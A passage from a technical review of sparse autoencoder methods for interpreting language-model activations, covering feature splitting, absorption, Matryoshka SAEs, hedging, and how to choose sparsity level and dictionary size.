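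The split between letters and digits corresponds to a difference in the model's predictions that the single latent in the small dictionary blurred. Both latents make further base64 tokens more likely, but the digit latent promotes another digit much less, probably because neighbouring digits form a single token, so one token of digits rarely follows another.

Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one had a latent for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". One dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

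Bricken and colleagues give two explanations. The model may represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, while the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to merge them. Or the model may really have a unit for "the" in physics. They think the second is at least partly right, because separate directions can only add their effects, promoting words that follow "the" and words that are common in physics, while a dedicated unit could predict the next word more precisely.

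Latents from a smaller dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so the dictionaries do not form a neat tree. Splitting may also have no natural end. Bricken and colleagues note that if some features are continuous, like the manifolds that SAEs tile with many latents, there may be no correct number of latents.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

A larger SAE may reconstruct activations better because it has new information or because it has finer versions of what the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these apart. It turns the smaller SAE into the larger one in steps:

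1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller SAE. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, call the latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
2. Insert the novel latents into the smaller SAE one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error after each.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles closely enough. Latents joined by these links form a group.
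4. Swap one group at a time, removing the smaller SAE's latents and inserting the larger SAE's latents in their place.

The swap is necessary because inserting a reconstruction latent without removing the latents it replaces counts the same information twice. If both SAEs have a dog latent with an activation of 2, the combined reconstruction contains the dog direction with a strength of 4.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time. Five of them show the trend:

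| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

With a threshold of 0.7, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE has an error of 3.29 where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE has errors of 2.52 and 2.23. The smaller SAE therefore does especially badly on text for which it lacks a latent, and the average over all 657 novel latents shows the same pattern.

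Inserting the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The larger SAE has an error of 2.22, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference between the two. Swaps reduced the error on average according to the paper's main text, but generally increased it according to an appendix caption. Both could be true if a few large improvements outweigh many small losses. Swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents.

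Some latents have no counterpart only because the SAEs were trained with different seeds. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when they compared SAEs of the same size, so the seed can explain only a small part of the 43%. It could explain more for SAEs that agree poorly across seeds, as many TopK SAEs do.

A low cosine similarity also doesn't guarantee new information. The greyhound latent from the earlier example would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three of its parts, because its similarity to each is only 0.58. But inserting such a latent should increase the error, because it would add the three directions a second time. The drop of almost 10% therefore shows that the novel latents as a group carry information that the smaller SAE lacks.

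Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They could again move gradually from one to the other, but had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4. They chose both thresholds by checking which latents reduced the error when inserted. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, so the proportions of novel latents in the two models are not directly comparable.

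The experiments show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but not that any larger one is complete. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, and Leask and colleagues did not test SAEs with millions of latents.

### Why sparsity favours combinations

Some reconstruction latents each closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign that larger SAEs combine latents as well as splitting them. Their example is the network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can learn either six latents for the individual colours and shapes or nine for their combinations.

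Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square contains each with a strength of 1. Reconstructing it with two separate latents takes an activity of 1 from each, so L0 is 2 and the L1 norm (the sum of the activities, which training penalizes) is also 2. A single combined latent with the direction (blue + square)/√2 gives the same exact reconstruction with an activity of √2, which lowers L0 to 1 and the L1 norm to about 1.41.

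An SAE can activate fewer latents per input by using one latent for each combination of features, but this takes up more of the dictionary. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it would need 10,000 combined latents instead of 200 separate ones. A small dictionary has no room for so many combinations, so combined latents should become more common as dictionaries grow.

A combined latent is less useful when the strengths of its features vary. If a pale square contains blue with a strength of 1 and square with a strength of 0.5, the combined latent alone cannot reconstruct it exactly. The closest reconstruction gives both a strength of 0.75, with a squared error of 0.125. Adding the blue latent makes the reconstruction exact, with activations of 0.71 for the combined latent and 0.5 for blue. The L1 penalty is still lower than with separate blue and square latents (1.21 against 1.5), but both options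 use two active latents.

Demian Till's 2024 post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* goes further, arguing that combinations can keep rare features out of the dictionary altogether. Suppose there are three features, two common ones that often occur together and a rare one, and an SAE with three latents. After learning the two common features, the SAE can use its last latent for their combination or for the rare feature.

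Whether the SAE uses its third latent for the common pair or the rare feature depends on how often each occurs. Suppose every feature has a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2. A combined latent reduces the loss by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12, each time the pair occurs. A latent for the rare feature replaces a squared error of 1 with a penalty of 0.2, which reduces the loss by 0.8 each time that feature occurs. Ignoring the slight shrinkage of activities, the combined latent reduces the total loss more if the pair is more than about seven times as common as the rare feature. Adding a fourth latent may not help the SAE represent the rare feature, because the SAE could use it for the same pair in different proportions.

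Till suggests that the many latents for "the" may combine directions that are separate in the model, such as those for "the", mathematical prose, topology and algebra. A small dictionary has room only for the most common combination, "the" in mathematics, while a larger one also has room for "the" in topology. If so, feature splitting is little evidence of how finely the model's own features are divided.

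One reader of the post trained an SAE on a few known, perpendicular features and found that it learned only combinations of them. Another tested Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on similar decoder directions, on an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. An SAE can therefore reconstruct almost as well with less similar directions, but the score does not show which dictionary is closer to the model's own features.

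A toy model can fairly test whether an SAE wrongly combines features only if those features sometimes occur apart or in different proportions. If "blue" and "square" always occur together with equal strength, the activations are the same as those of a network with one feature for blue squares, so an SAE that learns the combination is not wrong. But combined latents can also appear in toy models where three quarters of the activations contain only one feature.

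One reader thought it better to split features too much than too little, because researchers can still trace a model's computation through the pieces. Till largely agreed, but replied that an SAE full of feature combinations might miss rare features entirely.

### Dividing latents with a meta-SAE

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, which is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained theirs on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

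The "Einstein" latent also had meta-latents for astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby divided into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. One for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a latent's active meta-latents describe it. They gave a language model the meta-latents' descriptions and asked it to pick the latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent. But the four wrong answers were random latents, probably on unrelated subjects, so the model could have chosen correctly even if the meta-latents left out part of the latent's meaning.

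Comparison with smaller dictionaries gives stronger evidence that the large SAE's latents are composites. Many meta-latents had close matches in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE of comparable size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. The parts of the large SAE's latents are therefore much like the latents a smaller SAE learns directly from activations.

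The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But for a typical latent, the reconstructed direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the original, and the difference between the two is about two thirds as long as the original.

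This remainder matters for the claim that the latents are not atomic. Suppose GPT-2 has a direction specific to Einstein, and text about Einstein also activates directions for scientists, Germany and fame. An SAE can use one active latent instead of four by combining these directions. A meta-SAE would then find the three general parts, because many other latents share them, and leave the Einstein direction in the remainder. The latent would not be atomic, but the model could still have an atomic feature for Einstein. The remainder could instead be noise or other general parts. To test this, researchers could remove only the remainder from the activations and check whether the model still recalls facts about Einstein.

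The result also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, each decoder direction could have its own meta-latent, and none would be split. The "Einstein" latent is therefore divisible relative to a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, which may be divisible too.

### Feature absorption

A general latent can also remain in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It arises when features form a hierarchy. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" (the child) is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S (the parent).

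They first produced it with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, the child, active only when a more common feature, the parent, was active. The parent's latent kept the right direction but was no longer active when the child was present. The child's latent now had a direction that combined the two features.

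As with blue squares, this reduces L0 from 2 to 1 whenever the child is present. But it requires no extra latents. The child never occurs alone, so one latent for the parent by itself and one for the pair cover every case. Absorption can therefore happen even when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letter of various words. They trained a linear probe to find the direction for each letter and compared these directions with the latents of public SAEs. In one SAE at layer 3, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", which the model can spell. A latent specific to "short" was active instead.

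The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing its contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for answering "S". When the researchers first took out the S direction, removing the rest of the contribution had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short", even though the main latent, which appeared to represent that direction, was inactive.

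Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. Another SAE split the information about the letter L between a latent for lower-case "l" and one for capital "L", and a researcher can easily find and use both. The exceptions caused by absorption look arbitrary, and they are hard to notice because people usually judge a latent by the examples on which it is most active. Chanin and colleagues warn that these exceptions make latents unreliable for detecting bias or deception.

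*A is for Absorption* measures the absorption rate among tokens that the probe correctly classifies as starting with a given letter. The rate is the fraction of these tokens for which all the main latents for that letter are inactive and one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The paper calls this measure conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakly active. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the information to the position where it gives its answer.

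Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested, including L1 and TopK designs. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell as L0 increased. Adjusting these settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a dictionary into nested parts and train each part to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

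L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes m. Their largest SAEs had 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 inside.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for words starting with S, and only a larger one has a latent for "short". Suppose also that the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for S and one specific to the word. The smallest dictionary's squared error on "short" is 1 if the S latent is active, because only the word-specific direction is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Training therefore favours keeping the S latent active on "short", and the "short" latent has to add only the word-specific direction.

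On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the method greatly reduced absorption and splitting compared with a standard BatchTopK SAE:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train. Its decoder directions were also less similar to one another, which Bussmann and colleagues interpret as a sign of fewer combined latents. Its automated interpretability scores were about the same as the BatchTopK SAE's.

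They also trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, an ordinary SAE had one that responded to "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the general latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one latent for "Lily" and another for female names in general, and the general one was also active on "Lily".

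Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. The first-letter experiment supports this for absorption, since a different loss on the same model reduced the rate by about 90%. But the new loss requires the smallest dictionary to summarise every activation with few latents, so that dictionary will learn general latents whether or not the model has general features. For first letters, the probes and removal experiments give separate evidence that the model uses the general direction. A latent for female names would need the same kind of evidence.

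Nesting also doesn't settle whether the dictionary is unique. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

### Latents that persist in larger dictionaries

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a later theoretical paper, argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, an SAE would split a general latent even if the model represented the general concept and its subtypes separately, so splitting would not be evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy.

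*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), is the most direct challenge to the view that latents are unstable. Like Hillar and Sommer, they assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, but their uniqueness result also covers dictionaries of other sizes. Any other well-behaved dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly must use at least K latents for some activations. If it is smaller than the true list, it must use at least 2K for some.

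The nine-latent code for coloured shapes uses one active latent where the six-latent code uses two, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when every set of K features occurs together in many different proportions. The data don't meet this condition if blue squares always contain the same amounts of "blue" and "square", or if two colours never occur together. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of data for which giving combinations their own latents most reduces the number of active latents.

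Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. With the right level of sparsity, a dictionary that is too small to hold every feature approximately recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries recover more. This seems to conflict with Till's argument that an SAE may learn a common combination instead of a rare feature, but the objectives differ. In the theorem, the dictionary may use up to K latents on every activation without penalty, so merging two of them has little benefit, whereas an L1 penalty favors any merge that reduces the sum of latent activations.

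The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger sizes.

This result is compatible with the stitching experiments because the two studies compare dictionaries in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues ask how many of the small SAE's latents survive in the large one, while Leask and colleagues ask how many of the large SAE's latents are new. Most of a small dictionary can survive in a large one of mainly new latents. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which is about 2% of the largest dictionary.

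The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return if the dictionary grows further, giving the SAE both the parent and its children. Peng and colleagues checked this on three hierarchies: word prefixes, geography and biological species. Recovery at every level was best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of the parent fell and then rose again as the dictionary grew, so an experiment that stopped at a medium size would have shown only the loss.

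SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared latents, with 26 to 59% matching between any two of five collections. For principal component analysis, the match was mostly 0% and at most 15%. This is evidence that many latents do not depend on the particular text an SAE was trained on.

These findings weaken the claim that larger dictionaries only produce finer and less stable latents, although 30% of the smaller SAEs' latents did not persist at every size. They give less support to the idea that the persistent latents are atomic, because a common enough combination could also persist. An embedding of a whole text may also differ in structure from the single-token activations that most SAE studies use. The recovery principle holds only if the SAE's sparsity is close to the data's, and nobody knows the data's sparsity for a language model.

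## Choosing the sparsity level and the dictionary size

A researcher who trains an SAE has to choose its L0 and its dictionary size. If every activation is a sum of features from a fixed list, the correct dictionary size is the number of features on the list, and the correct L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If there is no such list, neither setting has a correct value, and some values are just more convenient than others for a particular purpose.

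Many teams choose the sparsity level and dictionary size by convention. For example, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, uses four times as many latents as dimensions and the sparsity penalty that brings L0 closest to 50.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse latents

Papers on SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0. Reconstruction generally improves when more latents can be active, so the curve doesn't identify a best L0. Researchers use the plot to rank designs by their error at a given L0, with lower error counting as better. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that this ranking can be backwards, because at a low L0 the wrong directions can reconstruct better than the right ones.

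For example, let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1. Each is present with a strength of 1 in half of the activations, independently of the other. Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents, uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, and can activate only one latent at a time. The correct dictionary has one latent for blue and one for square. A mixed dictionary keeps the square latent but replaces the blue one with (blue + 0.5 × square)/1.118, where dividing by 1.118 makes the length 1.

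| Activation | Share | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue only | 25% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Square only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Blue and square | 25% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The mixed latent reconstructs a blue square as 1.2 × blue + 0.6 × square, which is much closer than either correct latent can get alone. It also adds some "square" to things that are only blue, but this adds less error than the mixed latent removes on blue squares. If two latents could be active at once, the correct dictionary would have no error.

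Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, shared encoder and decoder weights and no offsets. If some activations contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Suppose two features are present but only the first one's latent is active. Adding a small amount ε of the second feature's direction to that latent reduces the error in proportion to ε. On other activations it increases the error only in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε always reduces the total error.

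The condition concerns the largest number of active features, not the average. In the example, mixing helps at k = 1 even though the average is exactly 1. A BatchTopK SAE with the same average could use two latents for a blue square and none for an empty activation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that a fixed k imposes the same sparsity on inputs with different amounts of structure. The mixing may often be slight, though. In the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered nearly every feature even though the number of active features often exceeded k. However, the test would have counted moderately mixed latents as recovered.

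### L0 too low and too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect on synthetic activations. Their smallest toy model has five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the last four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction, but nothing from one another. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of that direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this negative mixing to be common in language models, because most pairs of topics seldom occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless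 negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the 50 true directions and ran it with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so a plot of error against sparsity would have made the corrupted dictionary look better than the true one.

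An L0 that is too low is also harder to correct later than one that is too high. When L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the right features. When it was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong, probably because the mixed dictionary is a local minimum. Starting with too high an L0 is therefore safer.

### Detecting a wrong L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions should resemble one another. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the m decoder directions:

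c = (2 / m(m − 1)) Σ |dᵢ · dⱼ|

where the sum runs over every pair with i < j. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train SAEs of the same design and size on the same data, each with a different L0.
2. Calculate c for each SAE and plot it against L0.
3. Find the minimum. If the curve is flat there, find the "elbow", the point below which c rises steeply as L0 falls.
4. Where labelled data exist, check the result on a task such as sparse probing.

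If two latents for perpendicular features each contain a third feature with a coefficient of 0.3, the latents' similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so widespread mixing of this strength would be easy to see. In the 50-feature toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

An earlier version of the paper projected activations onto every decoder direction and used the nth largest projection as its measure. A latent unrelated to a text should have a projection near zero on its activation, so larger values suggest mixing. The measure worked best when n was about half the dictionary size, and it gave a similar elbow. The 2026 version uses pairwise similarity instead, which doesn't require choosing n.

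The new measure doesn't use the activations, so a set of random directions would score about as well as a good dictionary. A low c is therefore informative only when comparing SAEs that were otherwise trained in the same way. The argument also relies on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a model represents related concepts such as "dog" and "greyhound" with overlapping directions, the correct dictionary would have a higher c, and the minimum could fall at the wrong L0.

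### Whether most SAEs are too sparse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the procedure to SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and compared c with the SAEs' performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In Llama, c had a clear minimum, but at layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range. In both cases, probing performance was best near the elbow, at an L0 of about 200.

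At layer 12 of Gemma, c was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then found that most public SAEs had an L0 below 100. They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

The evidence is fairly strong for very sparse SAEs on the tested layers, since their c rises sharply and their probing results get worse. Probing alone would be weaker evidence, because an SAE with more active latents keeps more information about the text even if its latents are no purer. But for BatchTopK SAEs, probing results also got worse when L0 was far above 200, which extra information can't explain.

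The claim about most SAEs is less secure because it extends results from a few layers of two small models, with a single dictionary size, to SAEs on many other models. The best L0 probably also depends on dictionary size, since a dictionary that covers fewer of the model's features should have fewer latents active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one.

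A single L0 may not suit all latents. In BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 750, most projections were even closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group were very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer and others more mixed, because a BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to all its latents. A JumpReLU SAE can set a different threshold for each latent, which may be why its probing performance fell much less at a high L0.

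### When the dictionary is too small

Too few latents can cause the same kind of mixing as too low an L0. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and demonstrate it with a single-latent SAE. Suppose 30% of activations contain feature A alone, 10% contain A and B, and the rest are empty. A latent for A has an average squared error of 0.1 because it misses B. The best single latent has an error of about 0.07, but it matches neither feature because its direction contains about 0.3 times as much B as A.

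Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case. B occurs only with A, so adding B to the latent never makes it active more often. If B can also occur alone but is more common alongside A, the mixed latent sometimes activates on B alone. In that setting, a high enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing.

Hedging can also be negative. Suppose B appears in 10% of the activations that contain A and in 20% of those that don't. The SAE's offset can add 0.2 × B to every reconstruction, which is the best guess when A is absent. When A is present, the best guess is only 0.1 × B, so A's latent reduces the error by subtracting 0.1 × B. The proof about TopK SAEs leaves out offsets and covers only positive mixing, but a similar mechanism could explain the negative mixing in the five-feature experiment.

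To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, its direction should lose that part. The hedging degree is

h = average over old latents of (‖P δ‖ − ‖R δ‖)

Here δ is the difference between an old latent's direction in the extended SAE and its direction in the copy. P projects δ onto the span of the 64 new directions, and R projects it onto the span of 64 random directions.

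On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 made much less difference. In one example, a new latent responded to CSS style sheets, and the old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which often appears in links to style sheets.

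The sharp rise in small dictionaries is better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero. Learned directions concentrate where activations vary most, and any further training probably changes the old directions mostly there too. The new latents would then account for more of the change than random directions do, even without hedging. Comparing the new latents with 64 latents from another SAE would be a stricter test.

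A larger dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same tradeoff internally, because their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With each level weighted at about 0.75 of the next larger one, the SAEs did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures, though not on removing spurious correlations. The researchers don't expect one set of weights to balance hedging and absorption for every latent.

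### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. For each active latent, a description has to state which latent it is and how active it is. With B bits for the activity and m latents, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

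A public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token, if each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its value. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have only one active latent at a time, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006 with its value. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiply the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE has the shortest description of the three, but it is also the only one that loses information.

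Under the formula, doubling the number of latents adds one bit for each active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling reduces the total number of bits if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less at the same error. Minimising L0 alone would favour the larger dictionary even if L0 fell by only one.

Description length can also show when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of activations, and the description only needs to state which latents are active. The alternatives are two latents, or three that respond to blue alone, square alone and blue squares:

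| How often blue and square occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The combined latent gives a lower L0 in both cases, but it gives a shorter description length only when the features are strongly correlated. Using description length instead of L0 therefore removes one reason for the autoencoder to combine separate features. It still doesn't show which features the model uses, because the result depends only on how often the features occur together.

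On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description length had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents for nearly whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. Strokes are a plausible set of reusable parts, but the result comes from one simple dataset.

Comparing SAEs by description length requires them to have about the same reconstruction error. If the dictionary size is fixed, changing L0 also changes the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description length therefore can't be used to choose L0 for a given size.

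### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues found that an SAE's reconstruction error falls as a power law of its dictionary size. Researchers can use this to estimate how much a larger SAE would reduce error. But a power law has no minimum, so it can't identify a correct size, and researchers have to judge when a further reduction in error no longer justifies a larger dictionary. In the GPT-2 experiments of Leask and colleagues, error was still falling by about 7% with each doubling at the largest sizes.

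A lower error may not mean that the SAE has found more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing N latents among features. If each feature is a single direction, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common features. But if a common feature is a manifold, additional latents can keep reducing the loss by tiling it more finely, and rarer features may get none.

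In their model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

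It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of only about 0.05. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. If real manifolds are like this, covering one with thousands of latents would bring little benefit.

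The other exponent is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of public Gemma SAEs by frequency, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and suggest from these that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. They acknowledge that latent frequencies may be a poor guide to feature frequencies. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had a very close neighbour, which is some evidence that the latents do not densely cover manifolds.

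### Choosing for a task

The simplest alternative is to pick the settings that work best for a particular purpose. For models that outline structures in medical images, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation. The smallest had broad latents and the largest had many dead ones, so the paper chooses 16.

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) studies networks that store images as functions of position. It tests four dictionary sizes and five values of k, and chooses 4,096 latents with k = 32. Reconstruction had already stopped improving much at smaller dictionary sizes, but the paper chose the larger size because latents in larger dictionaries responded to smaller parts of the image, a criterion that does not apply to language models.

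Teams that make these choices are not claiming to have found a correct dictionary, and their choices depend on which measures they include. In a study of image generators, *D-Scope* (2026) recommends considering reconstruction, the share of latents in use and the share with enough example images to judge. Its TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had almost the same median score for how visually similar a latent's examples were (0.225 and 0.234). But 75% of the TopK latents had enough examples to be scored, compared with 6% of the JumpReLU latents, so comparing only similarity scores would have missed this difference.

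### When the criteria conflict

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) provides a clear example of conflicting criteria. It compares five designs on Pythia-160M, all with an L0 of about 32, and measures agreement between seeds with two scores, MCC and DCS:

| Design | Explained variance | MCC | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
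| Matching Pursuit | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

ReLU has the worst reconstruction but the best agreement on both MCC and DCS. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst MCC, though it does as well as TopK on DCS. Its dictionary had 874 duplicated latents, compared with 15 for TopK, which may account for some of its low MCC.

Choosing L0 involves a similar conflict. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. For reproducibility, the lower value is better, but the experiments on Gemma and Llama suggest that values this low cause mixing. The best L0 could be lower for GPT-2 than for the other models. Measuring both c and seed agreement on the same SAEs could test this.

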